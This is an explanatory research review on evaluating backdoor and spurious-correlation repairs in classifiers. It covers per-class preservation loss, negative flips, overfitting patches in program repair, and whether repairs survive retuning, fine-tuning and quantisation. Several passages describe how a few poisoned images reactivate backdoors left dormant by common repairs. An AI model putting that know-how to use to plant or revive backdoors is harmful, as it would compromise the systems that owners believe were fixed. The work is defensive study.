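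## How can one tell whether a fix has broken something else?

Average accuracy, the usual check on a repaired classifier, can hide serious damage to one class. On a test with 100 equally common classes, a 52-point loss on one lowers the average by only 0.52 points, and an equal gain on another would cancel it.

### Measuring the loss in each class

In September 2026 Song and colleagues proposed comparing each class with itself before and after the repair. They define the *preservation loss* of class c as

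D(c) = max(0, accuracy on c before − accuracy on c after).

A class that improves scores zero, so its gain cannot cancel another class's loss. The *worst-class loss* is the largest D(c). The *tail loss* is the average D(c) over the worst-hit fifth of the classes, which the paper writes as

tail loss = min over η of [η + (1 / 0.2C) Σ max(0, D(c) − η)],

where C is the number of classes. The best η is the loss at the edge of the worst fifth, so with 100 classes the formula averages the 20 largest losses. The tail loss shows how far the damage spreads. If one class in 100 loses 30 points and the rest lose nothing, the worst-class loss is 30 and the tail loss is 1.5. If twenty classes lose 30 points each, both are 30.

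Song and colleagues planted three kinds of backdoor (BadNets, WaNet and Input-aware) in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They then applied six of the repairs that work without knowing the trigger. They gave each repair clean data equal to 5% of the training set and ran it three times with different clean samples.

Every repair can go further or stop earlier, for example by removing more neurons or training for longer. The researchers saved several versions at different stages of repair, discarded those with an attack success rate (ASR) above 10%, and kept the one with the highest average accuracy. They looked at individual classes only after this selection, so the study describes the versions that someone using a conventional evaluation would have chosen.

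Brief fine-tuning and NAD never brought the ASR of the Input-aware attack down to 10%, so 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair remained. The table shows some of them, with changes and losses in percentage points.

| Data and attack | Repair | ASR after | Change in average accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | Fine-Pruning | 2.23% | 0.00 | 1.37 | 1.57 |
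| CIFAR-10, BadNets | ANP | 5.07% | −1.20 | 8.78 | 15.53 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | ANP | 2.27% | +2.20 | 4.32 | 16.67 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-aware | Fine-Pruning | 8.35% | +5.17 | 3.60 | 9.67 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-aware | D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
| GTSRB, WaNet | Fine-Pruning | 5.26% | +1.34 | 0.94 | 5.33 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | D3 | 0.01% | +0.44 | 4.54 | 17.22 |
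| GTSRB, BadNets | I-BAU | 0.01% | −1.01 | 10.95 | 29.44 |
| GTSRB, Input-aware | I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 | 6.60 | 25.19 |

D3's repair of the BadNets road-sign model would easily meet the criteria given earlier for the road-sign company (an ASR of at most 5% and a loss of at most one point of overall accuracy), but it lowered accuracy on one kind of sign by 17 points.

Checking accuracy only on the class the attacker chose can miss damage to other classes. In 36 of the 48 combinations, the attacker's class was never the worst hit. In the WaNet tests on road signs, no repair lowered accuracy on that class at all, while some other sign lost between 5.33 and 16.39 points. ANP often did hurt the attacker's class most, as an owner might expect, since the repair teaches the model to give that answer less often. The class that lost 52 points on CIFAR-100 was the attacker's, and it was the worst hit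 in all three runs.

The worst-hit classes vary from one repair to another, so there is no fixed list of fragile classes to watch. Song and colleagues listed the worst-hit fifth of classes for each repair and compared the lists in pairs, dividing the number of classes on both lists by the number on at least one. The median was 0.22. At that level of overlap, two lists of 20 classes would share about seven, compared with an average of four for two random lists.

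Results for one network are weak evidence about another. After ANP removed the WaNet backdoor from CIFAR-100 models, the tail loss was 2.63 points for the VGG19-BN network and 15.42 for PreActResNet18.

### How much of the loss is noise?

CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. If a model's true accuracy on a class is 70%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. The worst-class loss is the largest of 100 similarly noisy numbers, so it would be well above zero even if the repair had done no harm. Song and colleagues do not estimate how large it would be in that case.

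The original and repaired models are tested on the same images, so the noise in a class's measured accuracy change can be roughly estimated from how many answers switch between right and wrong. Suppose 20 of a class's 100 images switch, although the repair has not changed the true accuracy. Each switch is then equally likely to go either way, and the measured change has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 points. Across 100 such classes, the largest drop is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, or 11 points, and the worst fifth of classes drop by about 6 points on average. Under the pessimistic assumption that the two accuracy figures are completely independent, these drops rise to about 16 and 9 points.

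Fine-Pruning's worst-class loss of 9.67 points on CIFAR-100 and the tail losses of 3.60 and 4.32 could therefore be due to noise alone. ANP's loss of 52 points and D3's of 25 are far too large for that. Two of I-BAU's losses on CIFAR-100 are also far too large, 29.50 points with Input-aware and 24.50 with WaNet, although average accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points in both cases. ANP's loss of 16.67 points with WaNet would be borderline for the worst of 100 classes, but it fell on the attacker's class in all three runs, and random variation would not favor that class.

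The other two datasets have more test images per class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000, so only losses of up to about two points are plausibly noise. GTSRB averages 294 per sign, though the number varies by sign. Even for a sign with only 60 test images and 97.5% accuracy, the standard error would be about two points, so I-BAU's losses of more than 25 points on road signs are real. A loss of 5.33 points on such a sign would mean about three more misclassified images.

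The noise also weakens two of the paper's supporting arguments. Noise alone would make some classes appear to get worse after almost any repair, which could explain why Song and colleagues found that the tail loss on GTSRB stayed above zero even when average accuracy rose. It would also make the lists of worst-hit classes differ between repairs, even if the same classes were always the most fragile.

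Repeating the repair three times does not rule out a chance drop in accuracy on one class, because every run starts from the same backdoored model. If that model happened to do unusually well on that class's test images, all three runs would show a drop.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) shows that a model can score well on a test set by luck. Jordan trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set. He then split the test images into halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points.

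After a repair, the network's owner can use half the test images to find the class whose accuracy fell most and the other half to measure that drop. If the class only looked bad by chance, most of the drop will disappear on the second half.

Jordan also gives a way to estimate the noise. In his fully trained networks, an error on one image said almost nothing about errors on others, as if each image were a separate biased coin. If εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i, the variance in accuracy over n images is then

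(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual figure was 0.149. An owner could rerun a repair with different clean samples and apply the formula to each class, though Jordan found that the formula fails when training is unstable or the test images differ in kind from the training images.

The more groups one compares, the larger the gap that chance alone can produce between the best and worst. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) studied measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups of people, and found that every measure they tried exaggerated the differences. In one of their simulations, a model is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups of 50 people. Chance alone would typically put the best and worst groups more than 25 points apart. Resampling the data many times, the usual way to estimate a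 margin of error, made matters worse. The resulting 95% intervals never contained the true variation of zero in 1,000 trials.

Their remedy is to subtract the noise:

corrected variance = observed variance between groups − average sampling variance within groups.

Resampling requires a further correction, and with it the intervals contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of trials. When Lum and colleagues applied the uncorrected method to census data, they found a clear difference between racial groups in how often a model recognised high earners. After the correction, they could no longer rule out zero difference. The same subtraction would work on changes in class accuracy after a repair.

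The most thorough noise baseline comes from an older study of pruning to shrink networks. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 full networks and 30 pruned ones at each level of pruning, then tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than the average. Removing half the weights lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but 170 of the 1,000 classes differed significantly from the average change. Removing 90% of the weights raised that number to 637.

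The test behind these counts has a 5% false-alarm rate, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes should appear to change by chance. The mildest pruning, which removed 30% of the weights, appeared to affect 68 classes. Most of those may be false alarms, but chance can't explain most of the 637.

### Answers that change from right to wrong

A class can also keep its accuracy while the model gets different images wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an image a *negative flip* if the old model classified it correctly and the new one does not. The negative flip rate is

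NFR = (number of negative flips) / (number of test images).

A positive flip is an error that the update corrects, the reverse of a negative flip. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so very different updates can have the same effect on accuracy. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates this with two updates tested on ten examples. The first breaks one correct answer and the second breaks three, but the second also corrects two more errors than the first.

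Negative flips are common even without an attempted repair. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of images. If the flips were evenly split, replacing one network with the other would make about 5.2% of answers wrong and correct as many. Upgrading from AlexNet to the much more accurate ResNet-152 still produced a negative flip rate of about 3%.

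These figures suggest that a hot fix should, at a minimum, break far fewer answers than a full retraining would, because it starts from the old weights and should change little. If the road-sign company's repaired model has an NFR close to that of a retrained one, the company has lost the main advantage of repairing.

More recent research mostly concerns planned updates. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) added new classes to CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers and measured the negative flip rate (NFR) on the old classes. Ordinary retraining gave an NFR of 14.04% on CIFAR-100 and 9.15% on ImageNet, and their method reduced these to 9.26% and about 6%. With their method, the error rate on the old CIFAR-100 classes rose by about one point, so roughly 8% of images must have changed from wrong to right. Adding classes should disturb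 a model more than a small repair does, so these rates may not apply to hot fixes.

Ricci and colleagues explain many flips by the *margin*, the right class's lead over the highest other score. A slight change in the scores can flip an image with a small margin to a wrong class. An owner can therefore look for images that are still classified correctly but whose margins shrank during the repair, since the next change to the model could flip them. However, some flips affect images that the old model classified with high confidence.

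A repair method can limit the negative flip rate (NFR) during the repair as well as measure it afterwards. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an earlier method that requires the NFR to be zero or below a fixed value. The paper itself uses a similar limit when teaching a model to decline questions it cannot answer. The formal repair problem could include the same condition, NFR ≤ ν, alongside its limits on the fault and on lost accuracy.

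Yan and colleagues instead add a training penalty that grows as the new model's scores move away from the old model's, with more weight on images the old model got right. When they retrained the same type of ImageNet network, the penalty cut the NFR from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Fine-tuning repairs could use the same penalty on their clean images.

Some flips do not matter much. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine ImageNet pictures, including some on which pruned and full networks usually disagreed. The label was wrong or impossible to confirm for 20% of the disputed pictures, compared with 9% of the others, and 59% of the disputed pictures showed several objects. The company should look at its flipped photographs before counting them as damage. It should also consider how dangerous each flip would be, since reading a 50 km/h sign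 as 30 is less dangerous than missing a stop sign.

A classifier normally gives the same answer every time for the same image, so testing each version once is enough to establish a flip. A language model may answer the same question differently the second time. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) cites a proposal to ask both versions each question several times, because a flip between single answers may be due to chance.

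### Damage on harder images and to confidence scores

All these measures depend on the choice of test images. Brown and colleagues found that networks performed worse on degraded pictures after every kind of edit, which tests on sharp photographs alone would not have shown.

Pruning appears to carry the same risk. Hooker and colleagues tested pruned ImageNet networks on blurred, noisy and foggy versions of the test pictures, and on 7,500 natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. The pruned networks lost more accuracy than the full ones, and the gap grew as the researchers removed more weights. They removed the smallest weights, whereas Fine-Pruning and ANP remove suspect neurons, so the size of the effect may be quite different for those methods. The road-sign company can easily check by adding blur, fog and darkness to its test photographs and comparing the original and pruned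 models on them.

A repair can also damage a model's confidence estimates without changing any of its answers. Suppose the company sends a photograph to a human reviewer whenever the classifier is less than 80% confident. For one photograph, the scores of the two leading classes are 1 and 0, and the rest are negligible. The usual conversion to probabilities gives the first class 73%, so a person checks the photograph. If a repair doubles every weight in the last layer, the scores become 2 and 0 and the probability rises to 88%, so the photograph is no longer sent for review even though the classifier's answer is the same.

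The company needs to test calibration separately, because neither class accuracy nor the negative flip rate measures it. It can group held-out photographs by confidence and check whether each group's accuracy still matches its confidence.

### Patches that pass only their own tests

Software engineers met a similar problem in automatic program repair, where a tool searches for a change to faulty code that makes all the tests pass. *ComPass* (2026) gives the usual terms. A *plausible* patch passes the available tests, a *correct* patch also does what the developer intended, and an *overfitting* patch is plausible but not correct.

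Early program-repair tools produced many patches that passed their tests without correctly fixing the defect. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found correct patches for only two of those defects. Some of the tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, regardless of its output. Of the 110 patches that were at least plausible, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that could only delete code, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

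A backdoor repair can also score well on both conventional measures by stopping the classifier from ever predicting the attacker's target class. This reduces the attack success rate (ASR) to zero and, on a balanced test with 100 classes, lowers average accuracy by at most one point. ANP partly did this on CIFAR-100, where its 52-point loss was on the target class. An owner can use a repair that blocks the target class entirely as a baseline, as Qi and colleagues used Kali. A method that preserves the target class no better than this baseline has removed the class along with the backdoor.

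In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured overfitting by using two independent sets of tests on 998 faulty student-written versions of six small programs. The instructor wrote the first set from the assignment description. The researchers generated the second automatically to cover every branch of a model solution. GenProg's patches had to pass every test in the first set, but the median patch passed only 75% of the second.

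Patches did much better when they were built on the instructor's tests and checked on the generated tests than the other way round. More complete tests also led to better patches. Making the patches smaller did not reduce overfitting, so neural network repairs that rely on making the smallest possible change to the weights may not reduce it either.

Smith and colleagues found that repairing programs that already passed most of their tests was more likely to reduce than increase the number of independent tests they passed. A road-sign model that is 97.5% accurate resembles such a program because it has far more correct answers to lose than errors to fix.

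Overfitting is sometimes less common. *The Art of Repair* (2025) reports a manual check of 3,298 plausible patches written by language models, of which only 131, or 4%, were overfitting. The rate depends on the program, the tool and above all the tests, so a general figure cannot replace checking a particular patch. Some tools flag overfitting patches, but *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often evaluated them on an unrealistic mix of good and bad patches.

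### Tests that differ in kind

The simplest check is to withhold some tests from the repair process. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) centre on whether a test's result influenced the patch, because a test that did so is no longer independent evidence. One of the studies used two older language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Among patches that passed a set of generated tests, 50 of 229 (21.8%) failed the withheld tests for one model and 58 of 176 (33.0%) for the other. After the models revised their patches using the generated tests, more patches passed those tests, but the share of passing patches that failed the withheld tests rose to 25.5% and 35.9% respectively.

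The same thing happens if the road-sign company tests a repair, adjusts it and tests it again on the same photographs. Those photographs are then part of the repair set, even if no algorithm trained on them.

Testing a repair on a randomly withheld sample is not enough either. Suppose an engineer pastes a yellow square onto a hundred photographs of stop signs, builds the repair with fifty and tests it on the rest. Both halves share the same square, camera and assumption about the fault, so a repair that works only for flat, perfectly square stickers will still pass the test.

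Different kinds of test find different faults. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, researchers examined 877 patches that had passed a standard benchmark. Running all of the developers' tests exposed 68 as wrong. Comparing each patch's behaviour with that of the developers' own fix on newly generated inputs flagged 260 as suspicious, including 215 that the developers' tests had missed. But when the researchers inspected 77 of the suspicious patches by hand, they judged only 22 incorrect. They judged four correct and could not decide about the other 51.

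For the road-sign company, a different kind of test would include real stickers on real signs, photographed at dusk and from an angle, preferably by somebody who did not build the repair. It would also include stickers on other signs, to check whether the backdoor still works there, and genuine signs with yellow backgrounds, to check whether the repaired model now ignores yellow.

The company can also search where the repair is most likely to have done damage. After a rank-one edit, the overlap k*ᵀC⁻¹k measures how strongly the edit affects an input. If the company ranks ordinary photographs by this overlap and checks the highest ones first, it should find broken answers faster than it would with a random sample. It still needs the random sample to estimate how often the model fails in normal use.

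Comparing the repaired model's answers with the old model's requires no labels and can protect working behaviour, but the old answers include the fault. The same problem arises in program repair, where tests copied from a faulty program's output can pass only if the fault remains. Wu and colleagues describe a program-repair experiment that added automatically generated tests during the repair. The added tests reduced new damage in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but they did little to complete unfinished repairs, improving two and worsening two.

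A backdoored classifier's answers on photographs without the trigger are a reasonable reference for checking the repaired version, since they are mostly right. The answers of a classifier that relies on a spurious cue are a less useful reference, because the cue may affect them on any photograph. Some of its correct answers should change, as they did for the skin-lesion model, so somebody has to examine the images whose classifications changed to decide which changes were damage.

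## Does a fix survive later updates?

Owners keep changing a classifier after they repair it. The road-sign company may train it on photographs from a new camera, compress it to run on a cheaper chip, or repair another fault. Whether the first repair survives depends partly on whether it removed the fault or only suppressed it.

Suppose one weight sets how strongly the classifier responds to the yellow sticker, and the sticker overrides the rest of the sign whenever that weight is above 1.5. Clean training would have left the weight at 0, but the poisoned training raised it to 3. Lowering it to either 1.4 or 0 stops the attack and gives an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. If a later update raises the weight by 0.2, the backdoor returns in the network repaired to 1.4 but not in the one repaired to 0.

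A network can score low on a class it was meant to forget and still retain much of what it learned about that class. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes CIFAR-10 classifiers that were fine-tuned on nine of their ten classes to make them forget the tenth. Fine-tuning only the last layer reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, with 93.20% accuracy on the other nine, but the earlier layers still contained whatever they had learned about the forgotten class. Fine-tuning the whole network left accuracy on that class at 47.67% on average, so the shallower change scored better. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) warns that a class may reappear after such shallow unlearning if someone attaches a new output layer or fine-tunes the model.

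### Retraining on a few poisoned images

An ordinary update contains no triggered images, so it can bring back a suppressed backdoor only as a side effect. A poisoned update includes triggered images with the attacker's label. The road-sign company could receive one by accident if it bought more photographs from the supplier that planted the backdoor. Researchers also use poisoned updates to test whether a backdoor remains, because a network that still contains most of it should relearn it faster than one that never had it.

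Min and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind in 2024. They repaired backdoored classifiers, then trained them for five passes over a small set of images that included a few poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10 the set had 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the attack.

The table shows the ASR before and after this retuning for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. The SSBA attack uses a different faint pattern for each image, and the LC attack poisons images without mislabeling them. The FST repair briefly fine-tunes the network to shift its internal features, and the BTI repair reconstructs the trigger before fine-tuning.

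| Repair | BadNets | Blend | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (clean model) | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Fine-tuning with the true trigger | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| ANP | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94.0% | 2.5% → 99.3% |
| FST | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
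| BTI | 1.1% → 100% | 0.0% → 99.8% | 2.5% → 68.6% | 2.6% → 100% |
| PAM | 1.1% → 3.9% | 1.7% → 2.7% | 1.2% → 3.3% | 4.9% → 8.3% |

After retuning, the attack success rate, averaged over all settings, rose back to roughly 82% for models repaired by ANP and 85% for those repaired by FST. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal the backdoor's return. For the ANP model with the BadNets trigger, it was 93.75% before retuning and 93.76% after.

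The researchers deliberately kept the number of poisoned images low, noting that ten BadNets images instead of five would have considerably raised a clean model's attack success rate. The test therefore measures how much more easily a few poisoned images produce the backdoor in a repaired model than in a clean one. It doesn't show that the backdoor would return after an update without poisoned images.

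The model repaired with the true trigger did almost as well as the clean one. To make this repair, the researchers pasted the real trigger onto 10% of their clean images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the network. This also trains the network to ignore the trigger, so its resistance may come partly from that training and not only from losing the backdoor. Either way, the result is encouraging for the road-sign company, which knows that its trigger is the yellow sticker.

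Min and colleagues also showed that an outsider who cannot change the weights can sometimes reactivate a backdoor that a repair has left dormant.

### The path back to the backdoored model

To explain these results, Min and colleagues looked at the networks that lie between a backdoored model and its repaired version. If W₀ is the backdoored model's list of weights and W₁ the repaired model's, they tested

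W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

for values of t between 0 and 1. At t = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its backdoored and repaired values.

For most repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) had already risen above 20% by about the halfway point between the repaired and backdoored weights. With true-trigger repair, it was still 2% or less there and stayed low until the mixture was more than 80% backdoored. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop at the first low-ASR weights they reach, which are so close to the backdoored weights that a few poisoned images can pull the model back. Wei and colleagues explain outright failures of fine-tuning in a similar way, so their method, D3, pushes the weights further from the backdoored ones.

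Min and colleagues' remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), starts from trigger images reconstructed by BTI and a small clean set. If W is the current list of weights and L the loss on these images with their correct labels, PAM minimises

L(W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖).

In each round, PAM takes a step of length ρ from W back towards the backdoored weights, to a point where the backdoor is more active. It calculates the weight change that would correct the answers at that point, then applies that change to W. Once an ordinary repair has lowered the ASR, there is little left to guide further changes, but PAM still has errors to correct at the point it stepped back to.

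BTI and PAM use the same kind of reconstructed images, so comparing them is a fair test of the backward step. After retuning, ASR was 68.6% to 100% for BTI and 2.7% to 8.3% for PAM. This is better evidence for the explanation than the curves along the line, which show only a correlation.

PAM lowered average accuracy from 94.57% to 92.68% on the CIFAR-10 network, and from 73.10% to 68.23% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The researchers used different values of ρ for different triggers on CIFAR-10, which an owner who doesn't know the trigger could not do. They report that results change little once ρ is above 0.3, and suggest choosing it by clean accuracy.

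### What complete removal would require

In June 2026 Zhu and colleagues proposed a stricter goal than a low ASR. Let f_c be the model that clean training would have produced and f_u the repaired one. They define complete unlearning as

f_u(x) = f_c(x)

for ordinary images and for images with the trigger. A repair that only replaces the attacker's answer with another wrong one has a low ASR but fails this definition.

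A model's owner can't check the equation, because doing so requires f_c, and an owner who had f_c would use it instead of the repaired model. The equation is still useful for what it implies about the repair. Zhu and colleagues treat the model as having learned three tasks in sequence: the normal task, the backdoor and the unlearning. They then assume that its outputs change in proportion to small changes in its weights, as they do in very wide networks. Under this assumption, the unlearning should move the weights in the opposite direction to the shift that the backdoor caused, and at right angles to the direction of the normal task.

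Adding a second weight to the earlier example shows this. The first weight serves the normal task, and the second responds to the sticker. Clean training would have given (2, 0), and the backdoored model has (2, 3). A repair that adds (0, −3) restores the clean model exactly. A repair that adds (−1, −2) gives (1, 1), which stops the attack because the second weight is now below the threshold of 1.5. But a third of the backdoor's shift remains, and the model has lost half the weight it needs for ordinary signs.

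The owner knows neither direction, so Zhu and colleagues' method, BI-BAU, estimates both from altered images. It searches for images that make the backdoored model choose the attacker's class but that a clean model would still classify correctly. No clean model is available, so BI-BAU uses the model under repair in its place. It alternates between finding such images and training on them with the right labels, so the model should become a better substitute as the repair proceeds.

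Other terms in BI-BAU's objective enforce the two directions. During the search for altered images, they favor those whose internal features shift in the direction that separates the backdoored last layer from the current one. During training on these images, they discourage changes to weights that matter for clean images and encourage changes to weights that matter for the altered ones.

Most of the improvement comes from the terms aimed at the backdoor. In a test on four attacks, the average attack success rate after retuning was 65.67% with plain adversarial training. Adding only the terms that protect normal behaviour raised it to 74.62%, while the full method, which also includes the backdoor terms, lowered it to 5.50%.

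### How well BI-BAU holds

The next table gives averages over ten attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. SAU, like I-BAU, trains the model against adversarial patterns.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning | Worst attack after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32% | 97.00% | – | – |
| True trigger | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% | 70.80% |
| BI-BAU | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% | 33.77% |
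| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% | 82.50% |
| ANP | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% | 99.34% |
| BTI | 85.91% | 25.49% | 68.33% | 97.70% |
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% | 96.90% |

PAM fails mainly when the trigger's features overlap with those of ordinary images. The ASR after retuning was 82.50% for Refool, which uses reflections as triggers, and about 70% for SIG and Narcissus, which poison images without changing their labels. Zhu and colleagues blame PAM's dependence on BTI, which cannot reconstruct such triggers well. Against the Adap-Blend attack, PAM had largely failed even before retuning, leaving an ASR of 54.70%.

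Repair using the true trigger survived retuning for most attacks, but retuning raised Refool's success rate back to 70.80%. With BI-BAU, Refool's success rate after retuning was 11.60%.

The two studies' results differ widely on the simplest attack. With the BadNets trigger on the same type of network and dataset, the ASR after retuning for PAM was 3.90% in Min and colleagues' tests and 58.10% in Zhu and colleagues'. For ANP, it was 100% in Min and colleagues' tests and 3.60% in Zhu and colleagues'. The backdoored models and retuning details presumably differed. A retuning score therefore means little unless a clean model has gone through the same test.

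Inspecting a repaired network's internals does not reliably show whether the fix will survive retuning. Zhu and colleagues measured how closely each repaired model's internal response to triggered images still resembled the backdoored model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the WaNet attack, SAU scored 0.1765 and BI-BAU 0.1764, but retuning brought the attack success rate back to 96.10% after SAU and to only 12.80% after BI-BAU.

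BI-BAU's main drawback is lost accuracy. It lowered accuracy by about six points in the table and by eight on a vision Transformer, where the retuned ASR was also higher, at 19.30%. Zhu and colleagues then designed attacks that entangle the backdoor with the normal task. Against these, BI-BAU kept the retuned ASR to 7.70% but lost more than 17 points of accuracy. The road-sign company, which allows a loss of only one point, could not accept any of these repairs.

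Retuning has exposed the same weakness in models that combine images and text. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that fifty poisoned samples were enough to restore a high attack success rate after pruning-based repairs. Removing the backdoor's directions from the weights slowed the backdoor's return considerably.

### Ordinary updates: evidence from language models

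Most updates contain no poisoned data, and the best evidence on whether fixes survive them comes from language models. Researchers replace one fact in a model with another by calculating changes to its weights, then fine-tune the model on something else and test whether it still gives the new fact.

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. Two of their three editing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, are closely related to rank-one editing. They fine-tuned mostly on reasoning questions unrelated to the edited facts.

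The researchers measured durability with the edit flip ratio,

EFR = (edits that worked before fine-tuning and fail after it) / (edits that worked before).

If 90 edits worked and 18 of them fail after the update, the ratio is 20%. Like the negative flip rate, it counts losses that gains would offset in an average. After 10,000 edits to the model GPT-J, fine-tuning lowered the overall success rate by only 3.02 percentage points, but 18.18% of the edits that had worked no longer did. Other edits had started to work, apparently because fine-tuning had erased edits that conflicted with them.

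Fine-tuning often greatly reduced the success rate of edits. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, the rate fell from 93.23% to 50.45% with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Full fine-tuning of GPT2-XL after 100 edits reduced the rate from 97.18% to 18.04%. But the results varied widely between models. The average relative loss was 15.93% for GPT-J, 39.92% for Llama 2 and 40.84% for GPT2-XL. In a few cases the success rate did not fall at all, so an owner cannot rely on a typical figure.

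Facts a model learned in ordinary training are more durable than edited ones. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 that GPT2-XL already knew. They fine-tuned the model on web text, factual statements, film reviews or instructions, after deleting every text that contained key words from those facts. The model kept about 80% of its original facts throughout. It generally lost more of the edited facts, though how many depended on the editing method and the fine-tuning task.

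The model's confidence in an edit did not predict how long the edit would last. In one example, an edit made the model say that Apple, rather than Microsoft, had developed Windows Mobile 6.5, with a probability of 99.2%. After a little more than one pass of training on unrelated web text, that probability fell to 4.9%, and the model's most likely answer became Intel rather than Microsoft. A repair that fades may therefore produce a new error, which an owner who checks only for the old one would miss.

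### Can freezing layers protect a repair?

One precaution is to freeze the repaired layers during the update. Wen and Zhang found that this helped. When they edited an early layer of GPT2-XL and then trained only the last eight of its 48 layers, the model kept its edited facts as well as its original ones.

Cheng and colleagues found that fewer edits survived fine-tuning when they froze the edited layers. They made 1,000 edits to Llama 2, all of which worked at first. After they fine-tuned every layer, 90.55% still worked. After they fine-tuned every layer except the edited ones, only 60.30% did.

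The difference may come from which other layers were free to change. A rank-one edit takes effect only when its layer receives a key that overlaps with k*, the key used to build the edit. Training earlier layers, unlike training later ones, can change the key that the intended input produces. The edit may then no longer respond to that input, even though its own weights are intact. Wen and Zhang had the most success when they froze everything before the edit, while Cheng and colleagues left the earlier layers free. The studies also differed in their models and numbers of edits, so this explanation remains to be tested.

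If it is right, the company should freeze every layer up to and including the repaired one. That would work for a repair in an early or middle layer, but if the repair is in the last layer, there would be no layers left to train.

### How much of this applies to classifiers?

The same formula produces rank-one edits in language models and classifiers, and any later training can disturb them in both. However, the rates of loss measured in language models probably do not apply to classifiers. Cheng and colleagues made between 100 and 10,000 edits to each model, while a classifier's owner may make only one. Many of the edited facts were also false, so they contradicted other things the model had learned.

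Ordinary training on new, correctly labelled photographs of stop signs reinforces the answer that a backdoor repair was meant to restore, even though the photographs contain no stickers and so don't test the repair directly. I therefore expect a backdoor repair to survive clean updates better than an edited fact does, though nobody seems to have measured this.

Fixes for spurious correlations are less likely to last. If a clinic updates its skin-lesion classifier with new pictures in which coloured patches again appear only beside benign lesions, the model will learn to rely on the patches again. For this kind of fault, an ordinary update can have the same effect as a poisoned one without any attacker, and Min and colleagues' results suggest how quickly the suppressed reliance might return.

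The closest direct test on image classifiers is in *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), which deleted a class from a network and then trained the network on further tasks. Accuracy on the deleted class was zero straight after the deletion and still zero at the end. A separate test for traces of the deleted training data did no better than chance at either point. These results are encouraging, but the method used a class mask, which may itself keep the accuracy at zero, and deleting a class is different from removing a backdoor. No published test appears to have repaired a backdoored classifier, trained it further on clean data alone and measured the ASR again.

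### Compression after repair

Companies often compress a classifier before they install it in a car or a phone. One common method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer digits. This could erase a small repair. Suppose the stored values are multiples of 0.008. If a repair raises a weight from 0.104 to 0.107, rounding puts it back to 0.104. Repairs that make the smallest change sufficient to fix the error are the most likely to be lost this way.

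Whether a repair survives quantisation seems to be untested. *QNNRepair* (2023) avoids the problem by repairing networks after quantisation, and notes that earlier methods work only at full precision. A team that compresses its model could also repair it afterwards, or at least rerun its repair tests on the compressed version.

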